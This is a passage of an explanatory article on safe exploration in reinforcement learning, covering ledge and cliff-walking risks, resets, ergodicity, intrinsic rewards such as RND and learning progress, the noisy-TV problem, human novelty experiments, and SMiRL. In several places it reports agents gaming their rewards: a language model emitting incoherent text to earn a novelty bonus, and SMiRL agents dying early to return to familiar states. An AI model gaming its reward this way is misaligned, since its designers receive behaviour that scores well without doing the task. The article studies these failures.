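# Exploration and Safety in Agents That Must Keep Learning and Stay Intact

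## What exploration is and what an agent can lose by it

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to act by trying actions and observing the results. The agent may be a robot, a game-playing program or a language model that operates a computer. After each action it gets a number, higher when things go better, and it has to work out from those numbers what to do, without a list of correct actions. To learn this way it must explore, which means trying actions whose results it cannot yet predict. Some of those actions can destroy the agent, hurt someone or spoil skills it already has. In safe exploration, the agent stays within set limits the whole time it is learning as well as afterwards.

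### The basic terms

A *state* is the situation the agent faces, such as a robot's position and the positions of the objects around it. An *action* is one of the things the agent can do there. After each action, the agent receives a number called the *reward* and enters a new state. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions, usually expressed as probabilities, such as a 90% chance of going left in a particular state. If the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action, the model is a *Markov decision process*, the usual mathematical setting for work on the subject.

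The agent's aim is a high total of reward over time, and most methods count later rewards for less. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes this total, the *return*, as

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, the *discount factor*, is a number between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 that lies 15 steps away counts for 0.86, and one that lies 17 steps away for 0.84, so the agent has a reason to hurry. Murphy also reads the discount as an assumption about lifespan: it amounts to a chance of $1-\gamma$, at every step, that everything ends there. The *value* of a state is the return the agent can expect from that state onwards.

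Discounting also determines how much an agent has to lose, often without the designer intending it. Suppose an agent can earn 1 point per step forever and $\gamma$ is 0.95. Its future is then worth $1/(1-0.95) = 20$ points, so an agent that maximizes discounted reward would prefer an action that immediately gives it 25 points and destroys it.

Now for the choice that gives exploration its name. A doctor has seen drug A help six patients in ten, and has given drug B to two patients, neither of whom recovered. Prescribing A again *exploits* what the doctor knows. Prescribing B *explores*: it looks worse today, but two patients are very little evidence, and B may be the better drug. A doctor who never explores can stay with the inferior drug for ever, and one who always explores never uses what the trials have taught. (The example also has a patient in it, who bears the cost of the lesson.)

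The simplest compromise is the *epsilon-greedy* policy. The agent takes the action it currently rates best with probability $1-\varepsilon$, and picks at random from all available actions with probability $\varepsilon$. Each of the lower-rated actions therefore has a probability of $\varepsilon/|A|$, where $|A|$ is the number of actions (*A Survey of Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning*, 2025).

### A ledge

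Suppose a walking robot explores with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, so that one action in ten is random. Its route passes a ledge, where it can step forward, back, left or right, and stepping right takes it over the edge. The robot already correctly rates stepping forward as best, so it steps forward with probability 0.925 and takes each of the other three actions with probability $0.1/4 = 0.025$. Each pass therefore has a 2.5% risk of destroying the robot. Its chance of surviving $n$ passes is $0.975^n$, which is about a half after 27 passes, 8% after 100 and 0.6% after 200.

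Lowering $\varepsilon$ does little more than delay the robot's destruction. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the robot has a 78% chance of surviving 100 passes, but only an 8% chance of surviving 1,000. Knowing the danger doesn't help, because the random draw includes all four actions, even the one the robot rates worst.

A standard teaching example, *cliff walking*, is similar. An agent crosses a grid with a cliff along one side, and the shortest route runs right along the edge. Q-learning and SARSA, two classic algorithms, estimate the value of each action differently. Q-learning assumes the agent will act perfectly afterwards, and SARSA uses the action the agent actually takes next, even if it is random. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the Q-learning agent learns the edge path and falls off during training, while the SARSA agent learns a longer path further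 from the cliff. Simulations in *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) showed the same contrast with 30% random actions, and Q-learning agents did worse as the share of random actions rose.

So an agent can allow for its own random exploratory moves. But the SARSA agent learns about the cliff by falling off it. In the usual version, an agent that falls loses 100 points and returns to the start. It needs many of these restarts to learn the safer path, but the robot on the ledge cannot restart after a fall.

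### Resets

Most reinforcement learning research happens in simulators, where mistakes can be undone. Training runs in *episodes*, in which the agent acts for a while and then the simulator returns everything to a starting state. Sharma, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning*, put the usual interval between resets at 100 to 1,000 steps, a few seconds to a few minutes of operation, over thousands or millions of trials. For a physical robot, which a person has to reset, they thought one intervention every few hours or days might be reasonable, which means 100,000 to 1,000,000 steps between resets. *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (2023) gives replacing worn robot parts and clearing a workspace as examples, and describes such interventions as forgiving the agent its mistakes.

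*CRONOS* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much learning depends on this forgiveness in 16 simulated pick-and-place tasks. The study used reinforcement learning, with resets at different intervals, to further train two robot policies, OpenVLA and SpatialVLA. Other groups had already trained both policies on large collections of demonstrations.

| Scene reset after | OpenVLA success | SpatialVLA success |
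|---|---|---|
| every task (80 steps) | 65% | 65% |
| every 4 tasks (320 steps) | 37% | 25% |
| every 32 tasks (2,560 steps) | 0% | 2% |

Between resets the robot scattered the objects, and some ended up on the floor or out of reach. After that, no action could earn any reward, so the robot had nothing to learn from. A script that checked for lost objects at each change of task, and reset the scene if it found any, raised SpatialVLA's success at the longest interval from 14% to 64%. The 14% already includes a separate fix that returns the arm to its usual pose before each task. Training the robot to tidy up after itself did not help, partly because it could get stuck while learning to tidy.

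Resets also help an agent explore. In *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic*, Farrahi and Mahmood (2025) found that when they stopped resetting a simulated robot's body at regular intervals, a widely used algorithm covered the possible states poorly and learned slowly or not at all. Making the policy more random whenever performance stalled recovered much of the loss, but the added randomness would be dangerous for a robot on a ledge, where it could cause a fall.

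Still, constant resetting has a drawback. Wu and colleagues found that policies trained with a reset every four tasks handled unfamiliar object positions and long sequences of tasks better than policies trained with a reset after every task. The policies that were reset less often had learned from the mess left by earlier tasks.

### Ergodicity

The theory of exploration has its own version of the reset, the assumption that the environment is *ergodic*, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other by some policy. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, describe this informally as "any mistake can be forgiven eventually". They observed that nearly all exploration methods with performance guarantees treat this assumption as a harmless technicality, while most physical systems would break long before such a method had finished exploring.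 A crashed helicopter cannot fly back to its starting point. A skier who goes down into a valley with no lift may be unhurt but unable to get back up.

The two habits support each other. *Steady State Analysis of Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that episodic tasks are guaranteed to be ergodic, because the end of each episode leads back to a start. Tasks without episodes may not be. An experimenter who uses resets therefore builds the kind of world in which the theorems hold. More than a decade after Moldovan and Abbeel's work, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) states that nearly all of learning theory still assumes, openly or not, that the agent can recover from any error. Some of this theory compares the agent only with what was still possible after its mistakes, so an agent in a hopeless state gets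 a perfect score for everything it does there. There is a proof that, without some such assumption, agents that explore thoroughly enough meet disaster.

*Ergodic* also has a statistical sense, in which the average over many agents at one moment equals the average over one agent's long life. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a delivery robot for which the two averages differ. Each delivery earns 100 points, minus 1 for each time step. The direct route takes 10 steps and leads through a crowd, where there is a 1% chance that somebody destroys the robot. The safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route has the higher expected score per trip, about 89 points against 80, but a robot that always takes it will almost surely be destroyed eventually.

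Part of the trouble here comes from the short horizon. When expected points are added up over a series of trips, the safe route takes the lead on the 23rd. Baumann and colleagues describe a case in which a longer horizon makes things worse. A player stakes everything on each toss of a fair coin, and either gains 50% or loses 40%. The expected holding grows by 5% a round. But after two rounds, 100 points become 225, 90, 90 or 36, so only one outcome in four is a gain. As the game goes on, almost every player ends up near zero, and a few enormous winners keep the average up. The average is therefore a poor guide for an agent with only one life.

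The statistical sense cannot replace the first one, because safety depends on whether an agent can return from the states it enters. If every delivery robot eventually becomes scrap, the long-run average over robots equals the long-run average over one robot's life, since both are zero, yet no scrapped robot can recover.

### Two kinds of change, two kinds of loss

Exploration takes the agent into new states, and the agent changes as it learns from them. Murphy's overview distinguishes the state of the environment, the agent's internal state (its memory and beliefs about its surroundings), and the parameters of its policy (the adjustable numbers that determine how it acts). An agent typically starts each episode with a fresh internal state, but its parameters carry over, so a reset that restores everything else does not undo a bad change to them.

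Either change can happen alone. A cleaning robot with frozen parameters meets new states when it rolls into an unfamiliar wing of the building, and it may fall down a stairwell there. Another robot stays on its charger overnight while its parameters adjust to recordings from other robots. It meets no new states, but by morning it may behave quite differently and may no longer be able to mop the floor it mopped yesterday, because new learning can overwrite old skills. Both dangers appear in *The Barbados 2018 List of Open Issues in Continual Learning* (Schaul, van Hasselt and colleagues, 2018), which came out of a workshop on agents that live a single life without resets. Such an agent has to trade novelty against its chance of survival and decide how much old knowledge to give up for new.

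The losses are also of two kinds. An agent can harm others, as when a robot knocks over a vase on its shortest path but is not damaged itself. It can also lose its own *integrity*, meaning whatever it must keep intact while it learns: its ability to act, its goals, and its useful skills. A helicopter that crashes in an empty field destroys only itself. An agent can lose integrity even when nothing breaks. Sharma and colleagues mention a robot arm that pushes an object beyond its own reach, which makes the task impossible even though the arm and the object are undamaged.

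Protecting the agent and protecting people sometimes conflict. A delivery drone that loses power above a street market could come down on the stalls, where it would probably survive, or in the river, where it would not. A drone built only to preserve itself would choose the stalls, even though people could be hurt. So evidence that an agent protects itself is not evidence that people are safe around it, and a safety rule has to state whether it covers damage to the agent or harm to people.

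### The problem as posed in 2016

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) listed safe exploration as one of five research problems about accidents in machine learning. The topic was already established, and they thought it arguably the most studied of the five. They classed it among the failures that can occur even when the designer has specified the right objective, because the agent acts on too little experience. Their running example was an office cleaning robot, which should experiment with ways of mopping but should not put a wet mop in an electrical socket. They named both kinds of loss without separating them. A bad action may destroy or trap the agent, and a robot helicopter may also damage property.

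Amodei and colleagues observed that common exploration rules, such as epsilon-greedy and R-max, do nothing to avoid danger. Under R-max, the agent treats any action it has not yet tried enough as if it gave the highest possible reward. On the ledge, R-max is much worse than epsilon-greedy. If one trial is enough for an action to count as known, and no known action already gives the maximum reward, the robot tries a different action on each pass and goes over the edge by the fourth.

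They added that more sophisticated methods, which commit the agent to one exploratory plan over many steps, could do greater harm than random actions. If the ledge were ten steps from the robot's usual route, an epsilon-greedy robot would go straight over it only by drawing the same wrong action ten times in a row, which has a probability of about $0.025^{10}$, or one in ten thousand trillion. A robot that set out to explore in that direction would reach the edge. Random exploration is so inefficient that it rarely takes an agent far from familiar states, which gives some protection against distant dangers, and better exploration removes that protection.

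Amodei and colleagues noted that engineers often avoided disasters with hard-coded rules, such as a manoeuvre that takes over whenever a helicopter comes too close to the ground. This works when the possible disasters are few and the designers can list them all, but Amodei and colleagues doubted that anyone could do so for an agent that ran a power grid. They also thought that many dangers could be predicted from very little knowledge. For example, a person needs to know very little about tigers to see that buying a book about them is safer than buying one. They suggested several ways to use such knowledge, including expert demonstrations, practice in simulation, free exploration inside a region where the agent can recover from even the worst action, and human approval of risky steps. The weakness of human approval is that an agent may explore too often or too fast for anyone to check, so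 it has to judge for itself which actions are risky enough to ask about. For experiments, they proposed a broad set of toy environments with different physical and abstract traps, regular enough that a clever agent could foresee them and varied enough that it could not succeed by memorising a few.

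## Novelty, surprise and learnable complexity as rewards

Random actions rarely take an agent far. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game with deadly obstacles and rewards hundreds of steps apart, a program that presses buttons at random leaves the first room once every few million steps, according to Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*. To get an agent further, designers often add an *intrinsic reward*, which the agent computes from its own experience or beliefs, to the *extrinsic* reward that comes with the task:

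$$r_t = r_t^{\text{ext}} + \beta\, r_t^{\text{int}}$$

The number $\beta$ sets the weight given to exploration. *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2022) strictly defines an intrinsic reward as one that depends on how the agent's observations compare with one another, not on what they mean. So a robot gets the same intrinsic reward for a ledge and a doorway if it has seen them equally often and predicts them equally well.

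### Optimism about the unknown

Many intrinsic rewards rest on optimism. An optimistic agent assumes that an action it has hardly tried is about as good as the evidence allows. If the assumption is right, the agent has found something good, and if it is wrong, the agent finds that out by trying. R-max is the extreme version. A *count-based bonus* is milder:

$$r^{\text{int}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{N}}$$

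Here $N$ is the number of times the agent has visited a state or tried an action. The bonus uses a square root because the uncertainty of an average over $N$ trials shrinks as $1/\sqrt{N}$, so halving it takes four times as many trials. *Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) credits work from 2002 and 2008 with showing that this bonus balances exploration and exploitation almost optimally when the states are few enough to count.

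In the example of the doctor with two drugs, suppose ten patients have had A and two have had B. With the bonus, A scores 0.6 + 0.32 = 0.92 and B scores 0 + 0.71 = 0.71, so the doctor keeps prescribing A. But A's bonus shrinks with every patient who takes it. Once 88 patients have had A, if six in ten still recover, its score drops just below B's and the doctor tries B again. If that third patient on B does not recover either, B's score falls to 0.58. A's score cannot fall that low while its recovery rate holds, so the doctor never returns to B.

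All this assumes that the agent can recover from its mistakes. The walking robot on its ledge earns the full bonus for stepping to the right because it has never taken that step, whereas a robot that was pessimistic about the unknown would stay on the path.

Counting also needs states that repeat, and a camera almost never records exactly the same picture twice. In 2016 Bellemare and colleagues introduced a substitute, the *pseudo-count*, which *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017) extended to neural networks. A density model learns how probable each picture is. If it gives a picture probability $\rho$ before training on it and $\rho'$ afterwards, the pseudo-count is

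$$\hat N = \frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho'-\rho}$$

If seeing a picture once more raises the probability the model gives it from 1% to 2%, the pseudo-count is about 1. If the probability rises only to 1.01%, the pseudo-count is about 99, because a familiar picture hardly changes the model. Pseudo-counts therefore depend on the model, and *Approximate Exploration through State Abstraction* (2018) showed that they can grow faster or slower than true counts, so the agent explores too little or too much. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) pointed out that even an exact count can mislead, because an agent may already know what to do in a situation it has rarely seen. For example, a driver usually knows how to drive on an unfamiliar road.

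### A wall, a screen and a puzzle

Suppose a robot can look at a blank wall, a screen of 10,000 dots that each turn black or white at random every second, or a box with eight switches and eight lamps. Each switch always flips the same set of lamps. At first, the robot considers all 256 possible sets equally likely for each switch.

A count-based bonus soon runs out at the wall, where it is 1 on the first look and 0.1 by the hundredth. On the screen it stays at 1, because no picture ever comes back. *State entropy* treats the screen in much the same way. It scores a whole policy by how evenly the agent spreads its time over states,

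$$H(d) = -\sum_s d(s)\log_2 d(s)$$

where $d(s)$ is the share of time in state $s$. The screen scores 10,000 bits and the box at most 8, whether or not the robot ever works out the switches.

*Prediction error* rewards the agent by the squared distance between its predicted and actual next observations, $\lVert s_{t+1}-\hat s_{t+1}\rVert^2$. A related reward, *surprisal*, $-\log_2 \hat P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$, is high when the agent's model gave the observation a low probability. The first press of each switch yields 8 bits of surprisal and later presses yield none. Every new picture on the screen yields 10,000 bits.

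Burda and colleagues proposed *random network distillation* (RND) to get rid of this difficulty. One neural network, $f$, has random weights that never change, and a second, $\hat f$, learns to copy its output on the pictures the agent has seen. The reward is the copying error:

$$r^{\text{int}} = \lVert \hat f(s) - f(s)\rVert^2$$

The copying network's error is large for unfamiliar pictures. $f$ always gives the same output for the same picture, so the agent never has to predict a random event. But each picture of dots is new to the copying network, so the bonus fades only once the network copies $f$ well on noise in general.

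The remaining rewards depend on improvement. *Information gain* measures how far an observation moves the agent's beliefs about the world's rules, $\theta$:

$$r^{\text{int}} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\theta\mid \text{new data})\,\Vert\,p(\theta)\big)$$

*Learning progress* compares the agent's model before and after an update, $\log \hat P_{\text{new}}(s'\mid s,a) - \log \hat P_{\text{old}}(s'\mid s,a)$. *Compression progress* is the number of bits saved, $L_{\text{old}}(h)-L_{\text{new}}(h)$, when the agent finds a shorter way to store its whole history $h$. A record of 1,000 lamp patterns takes 8,000 bits. Once the robot knows the rule, it needs 64 bits for the switches and 8 for the first pattern, because it can work out the rest from its own presses.

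| Reward | Blank wall | Random dots | Switch box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit count | fades | 1 per picture, forever | fades as patterns repeat |
| State entropy | 0 | 10,000 bits | up to 8 bits, understood or not |
| Surprisal | soon 0 | 10,000 bits per picture, forever | 64 bits in all, then 0 |
| RND | fades | fades slowly, if at all | fades as patterns repeat |
| Information gain | soon 0 | 0 once the robot knows the dots are random | 64 bits in all, then 0 |
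| Learning progress | soon 0 | about 0 | positive until learned, then 0 |
| Compression progress | a few bits, once | 0 | about 7,900 bits, once |

*Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008) describes two of these cases as boring because neither leaves the agent room to improve. An agent sitting in the dark can already compress everything it sees, and an agent in front of white noise can compress nothing. Schmidhuber's reward therefore favours intermediate complexity, since an agent makes no further progress on what it already predicts and none yet on what is far beyond its ability. The intermediate level changes as the agent learns, so a robot that has mastered eight switches would do best to move on to a box with sixteen. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (Ady, Shariff and colleagues, 2022) mentions a robot dog from 2007 that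 shifted its attention to progressively harder situations.

The drawback is that complexity depends on the learner. The output of a good random-number generator follows a short rule, but an agent that cannot find the rule makes no progress and abandons the output, as it would true noise. It may also give up on a skill if it takes a long time to start improving.

### The noisy-TV problem

Researchers call the pull of the random screen the *noisy-TV problem*. Achiam and Sastry (2017), in *Surprise-Based Intrinsic Motivation for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, wrote down the quantity that an agent ought to seek, which is the divergence between the world's true probabilities $P$ and those of its model $\hat P$. It has two parts:

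$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\Vert\,\hat P) = H(P,\hat P) - H(P)$$

The first part is the average surprisal, and the second is the randomness of the world. For the screen, both equal 10,000 bits once the robot has learned that the dots are random, so the difference is zero. But an agent that does not know $P$ cannot compute the second part. The surprisal reward leaves it out, so all the reward the robot still gets from the screen comes from noise.

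Achiam and Sastry thought this weakness of surprisal might matter little, because an agent that finds the task's own rewards early no longer needs the bonus. In their robot simulations, surprisal was more reliable than learning progress. In one simple task, the agent's model became accurate so quickly that learning progress gave no reward. However, the simulations contained no randomness, so they could not reveal this weakness.

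Burda and colleagues saw this failure in a version of *Montezuma's Revenge* that sometimes repeated the last button press at random. An agent with a prediction-error bonus kept stepping back and forth between two rooms, because near the boundary it could never predict which room it would be in next. It averaged 400 points, compared with 2,497 for an agent with no bonus, 4,753 for an average human and 8,152 for an agent with RND.

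That was a landmark result, but RND has weaknesses. Its bonus vanishes as the copying network improves, according to *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023), and *Flipping Coins* notes that it was not known how quickly the bonus falls with repeated visits. In *Beyond Surprise* (2024), Le, Do and colleagues gave an agent in a maze a television that it could watch at any moment. RND did worse there than no bonus. Their own method, which rewards an agent for kinds of prediction error it has not met before, scored 0.90 out of a possible 1, compared with 0.85 for the agent without a bonus.

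Newer work addresses these weaknesses. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) replaces RND's fixed outputs with samples from a normal distribution, which allows an exact analysis of how the bonus shrinks. In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) reduced the computation needed to measure learning progress enough to use it as a reward in games. One network predicts the next observation. Another predicts what the first network's error would have been before its latest update, and the reward is this predicted error minus the first network's actual current error. On noise, the two errors are about equal, so the reward is near zero. Assuming normally distributed noise, they proved that the reward is zero only when information gain is zero.

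They tested the method on a simulated car in a valley, with an extra action that froze the car and fed the agent random numbers. The table gives the share of possible positions and speeds that the agent explored.

| Reward | Without the noise action | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress (Hou and colleagues) | 77% | 67% |
| Disagreement among several models | 91% | 61% |
| RND | 46% | 28% |
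| Prediction error on features the agent controls | 91% | 13% |

Without noise, learning progress explored less than two of the other methods did, but it kept most of that exploration when noise was added. Its lead over the disagreement method is smaller than the spread across its five runs, though the collapse in the last row is far too large to be chance.

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) observes that a language model trained with a novelty bonus can raise its score by producing its own noise, in the form of incoherent text. It also notes that no one has yet compared the existing methods on a common benchmark.

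### When the best policy for a bonus does not explore

When an agent explores badly in an experiment, the cause may be the reward itself or the agent's failure to learn to maximize it. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) removes the second possibility by deriving mathematically which policies maximize each reward.

The main example is a machine with an alarm that either rings once, after an unknown delay, or never rings. At startup the agent makes a permanent choice between inspecting the machine and playing with it. Inspecting reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, then switches the display off. Playing keeps the display on, showing random digits and colours whose probabilities the agent already knows. An agent that plays can never make up for the missed inspection, because an alarm that has been silent so far could still ring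 later. Yet the best policies for surprisal all choose to play, and so do the best policies for a count-based bonus over 64 steps or more. In a separate three-state example, the best policy for state entropy moves to an uninformative random state and stays there.

Information gain does better when later rewards are discounted, since the best policy is then to inspect. Without discounting, inspecting and playing tie, because an agent that watches forever collects the same two bits on average. Two other rewards, which measure the size of each change in belief, wrongly favour learning three facts one by one over learning four at once. Viteri and colleagues constructed a score that always ranks the more informative policy higher, but proved that no algorithm can compute such a score in every case.

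A bonus can also lead an agent to neglect the task. Suppose an agent receives a count-based bonus of 1 for every picture of dots, with bonus weight $\beta = 0.01$ and discount factor $\gamma = 0.99$. It can expect a discounted total of $0.01/(1-0.99) = 1$ point from watching forever. If completing the task gives 1 point, ends the episode and takes more than one step, watching is the better choice. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reviews two recent corrections that, for certain kinds of bonus, provably leave the best policy for the task unchanged. One of them, PBIM, changes the bonus so that the agent loses on leaving a state whatever it gained by entering it.

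Designers also choose how long the agent remembers what it has seen. A lifelong bonus runs out permanently, while an episodic bonus resets every episode. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) notes that episodic bonuses have driven progress in games that generate a new map for each episode, where a room that resembles an old one may still be worth visiting.

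### Novelty and surprise in people

So far novelty and surprise have both served as rewards, and many papers treat them as near-synonyms. Xu, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2021), in *Novelty is not surprise*, separated them with the example of a fridge. If you know that your flatmate has sent the fridge for repair, the kitchen without it is novel to you but not surprising. They defined the novelty of a state by how rarely a person has met it, and the surprise of a transition by how improbable it was under the person's model:

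$$\text{novelty}(s) = -\log\frac{C(s)+1}{t+11}, \qquad \text{surprise} \propto \frac{1}{\hat P(s'\mid s,a)}$$

$C(s)$ is the number of encounters with state $s$ in $t$ steps, and 11 is the number of states in the experiment. After 100 steps, an image that someone has seen 40 times has a novelty of 1.0, and one they have not yet seen has a novelty of 4.7.

Twelve people searched for a goal image by clicking one of four discs under each picture. Seven pictures formed a path to the goal. At each of them, one disc led onwards, one did nothing and two led to a group of three "trap states", where one disc in four led back to the start of the path. Because of these states, random clicking would have taken about 10,000 actions to reach the goal. The participants needed 118 on average to find the goal the first time, without any sign of progress, and fewer than 20 after that.

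Novelty-seeking best explained people's choices during the first search. People kept falling into the trap states, so those states became familiar, while the pictures near the goal stayed rare. A model based on novelty-seeking correctly predicted 51% of individual choices in this phase, compared with 46% for the best model based on seeking surprising transitions, 36% for the best model based on optimistic starting values, and 25% for chance. Xu and colleagues also tested whether people had simply treated the most frequent pictures as bad, but models with such a fixed penalty fitted much worse.

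After the fifth success, the experimenters secretly swapped two pictures on the path. People adapted quickly at the swapped pictures and kept their old habits elsewhere. To reproduce this, the model had to learn over eight times faster from a highly surprising transition than from an expected one. So in this experiment, novelty acted as a reward, and surprise determined how much people learned from an event.

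The result is only suggestive, because the study had twelve participants. The maze also favored novelty-seekers, since the rarest pictures were the ones closest to the goal. Some artificial agents now use both novelty and surprise. *Integrating Novelty and Surprise for Experience Prioritization and Exploration* (2026) treats the two signals as complementary in agents that learn from images.

### People who explore too much

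A later experiment from the same group removed the advantage. In *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025) built a maze of 61 pictures. Six formed the path, two were trap states and three were goals worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs. The other 50 were a human version of the noisy TV and brought no one nearer to a goal. One disc at the fourth picture on the path led to a random one of these 50 pictures. From there, two discs led to another random one and the third led back.

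The participants had to reach a goal five times. They knew that there were three goals, but not that the layout made them almost certain to find one particular goal, with odds of about one in a hundred million for the others. The value of that goal was set at random for each person. The analysis covers 57 of the 63 people recruited: 21 who kept finding 2 francs, 19 who found 3 and 17 who found 4.

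People who had found the smaller prizes searched longer and spent more time among the random pictures. The 2-franc group had good reason to look for something better, but their searches were no shorter in the last round than in the second. Some of the 4-franc group also kept visiting the random pictures, though they already had the best prize. They are unlikely to have done this because they didn't know the route. When people were asked afterwards to draw the maze, 30 of the 57 drew the entire path correctly, and at least three-quarters got each link right.

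Modirshanechi and colleagues then fitted four models, which assumed that people seek novelty, information gain, surprise or no intrinsic reward. An agent that seeks information gain eventually loses interest in the random pictures, because it has nothing more to learn from them. The novelty model fitted most participants best, with information gain second. It predicted just over 40% of choices in the first round, where chance was 33%, and over 60% in the last. It has around 30 adjustable parameters, and the researchers regard it as a summary of the data that may not match how people decide. They excluded four people who took more than three times their group's average number of actions, which they interpreted as inattention. Three of the four were in the 4-franc group, so if some of them were avid explorers, the study understates the effect.

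The finding is hard to reconcile with a 2021 study by Ten and colleagues, which Hou and colleagues cite as evidence that people keep track of their own learning progress. The tasks may explain the difference, since Modirshanechi's participants were looking for money, and the researchers leave open whether people explore in the same way without a prize. Some curiosity clearly does stop, such as what Ady and colleagues call *specific curiosity*, the wish for one particular piece of information, which ends when the person gets it. A reader who has finished a detective novel, for example, looks for a different book. Participants who saw the random pictures had no specific question to answer, and Modirshanechi and colleagues compare the pictures to an endless feed of videos.

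### Danger as a source of novelty

Burda and colleagues noticed that once their RND agent had collected all the points it could reliably get, it often kept interacting with dangerous objects. It jumped back and forth over a moving skull, walked between laser gates, and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. They suggested that dangerous states are hard to reach and so stay rare in the agent's experience, which keeps the bonus high.

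The way Burda and colleagues counted rewards encouraged this. The return from the game's own points stopped at "game over", but the return from the exploration bonus carried on into the next game, so an agent that died lost only the time it took to play its way back. Agents trained this way found more rooms. The researchers argued that a human player reasons similarly when she risks a difficult jump to reach a secret room. That reasoning works in a game, but the same accounting would be wrong for a robot that cannot start again.

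Achiam and Sastry met the opposite problem. If the bonuses are negative on average, the agent loses points with each further step and does best by dying early. They removed this incentive by raising all bonuses until the average was no longer negative. Schmidhuber had acknowledged that his approach assumes a better explanation of the past can only help, "ignoring the possibility that curiosity may actually be harmful".

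## Agents that seek predictable states

If seeking novelty can lead an agent into danger, a designer might instead reward the agent for staying in familiar states. Falls, fires and fights mostly lead to states an agent rarely encounters, so an agent rewarded this way should avoid them. Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019) built such an agent in *SMiRL* (surprise minimizing reinforcement learning). They argued that in most simulated worlds little happens until the agent does something skilful, while in the real world the weather and other agents bring novelty whether or not the agent seeks it. In the real world, then, keeping conditions stable may be harder than finding novelty.

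### How SMiRL works

A SMiRL agent gets no points from its task. It keeps a running estimate of how probable each state is, $p_\theta(s)$, which it fits only to the states it has met since the episode began. Each step then has three parts:

1. The policy chooses an action from the current state, the fitted numbers $\theta$ and the time $t$.
2. The agent enters a new state and receives the logarithm of the probability its estimate gave that state, $r = \ln p_{\theta_t}(s_{t+1})$.
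3. The agent adds the new state to its record and refits the estimate.

An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the total.

A state with probability 0.9 gives a reward of $\ln 0.9 = -0.11$, and one with probability 0.1 gives $\ln 0.1 = -2.30$, a penalty about 22 times as large. An agent that spends 90% of its time in the first state and 10% in the second loses 0.33 per step on average, while one that divides its time evenly between two states loses 0.69. These average losses are the state entropies (in natural logarithms), so the best policy is the one whose states vary least.

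Berseth and colleagues used a version of Tetris with a board 4 squares wide and 10 high, and the estimate holds the probability that each square is full. Suppose every square has been full a tenth of the time. An empty board then gives a reward of $40 \times \ln 0.9 = -4.2$, and each filled square lowers it by 2.2. The agent therefore gains by clearing rows, even though the reward has no term for rows.

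The policy needs $\theta$ and $t$ because the same state earns different rewards as the record grows. They also let the agent plan ahead. Suppose a robot has stood outdoors for 20 steps, has seen four kinds of weather five times each, and can enter a shelter where nothing changes. Its estimate starts with one imaginary sighting of each kind of weather and of the shelter, so that no probability is zero. The first step indoors earns a reward of −3.2, compared with about −1.4 for another step outdoors. By the eighth step indoors, the shelter gives the higher reward, and after about 20 steps indoors the robot's total reward is higher than it would have been outside.

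Berseth and colleagues call $-\ln p_\theta(s)$ the *surprise* of a state, but it is closer to novelty as Xu and colleagues measured it, with the count restarting in each episode.

### Tetris, Doom and a cliff edge

After 3,000 rounds of training, the SMiRL agent played Tetris almost perfectly and without losing, matching an agent trained directly to avoid losing. Agents with novelty bonuses, including RND, built increasingly varied patterns of blocks, and their scores fell. In two scenarios from the shooting game Doom, where enemies throw fireballs, the SMiRL agents learned to dodge, while the agents with novelty bonuses got worse with training.

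A simulated two-legged robot started out sliding towards a cliff at 1 metre per second. With SMiRL, it learned to brace itself against the ground and stay at the edge. It also learned to stay on a thin pedestal while random forces pushed it and boxes flew at it. Novelty-seeking robots jumped off the cliff and the pedestal.

SMiRL rewards predictable states, but its agents sometimes also needed a bonus for novel ones. On a treadmill, the agent did not find a good way to walk until the researchers added a novelty bonus. In a maze with pursuing enemies, the agent did not reach the safe room with SMiRL alone. With a count-based bonus, it learned to search for the doors, which led to more surprise early in the episode and much less later. The two rewards can work together because the bonus compares a state with the agent's whole past, while SMiRL compares it only with the current episode.

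These results are weaker evidence about survival than they look, because an agent of this kind avoids death only when death leads to unusual states. In Doom, the agents learned to die as soon as possible because a restart took them back to the familiar opening scene. The researchers had to make them invulnerable during training. In Tetris, the agents quickly piled pieces into a single tower to end the game. The researchers stopped this by clearing the board after each loss and continuing the episode and its record. The Tetris reward can never be positive, which adds the same incentive to die early that Achiam and Sastry had encountered. When the researchers also fixed the length of the robot's episodes, SMiRL still reduced falls at the cliff and on the pedestal, but training was difficult on the treadmill.

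### Stable and unstable environments

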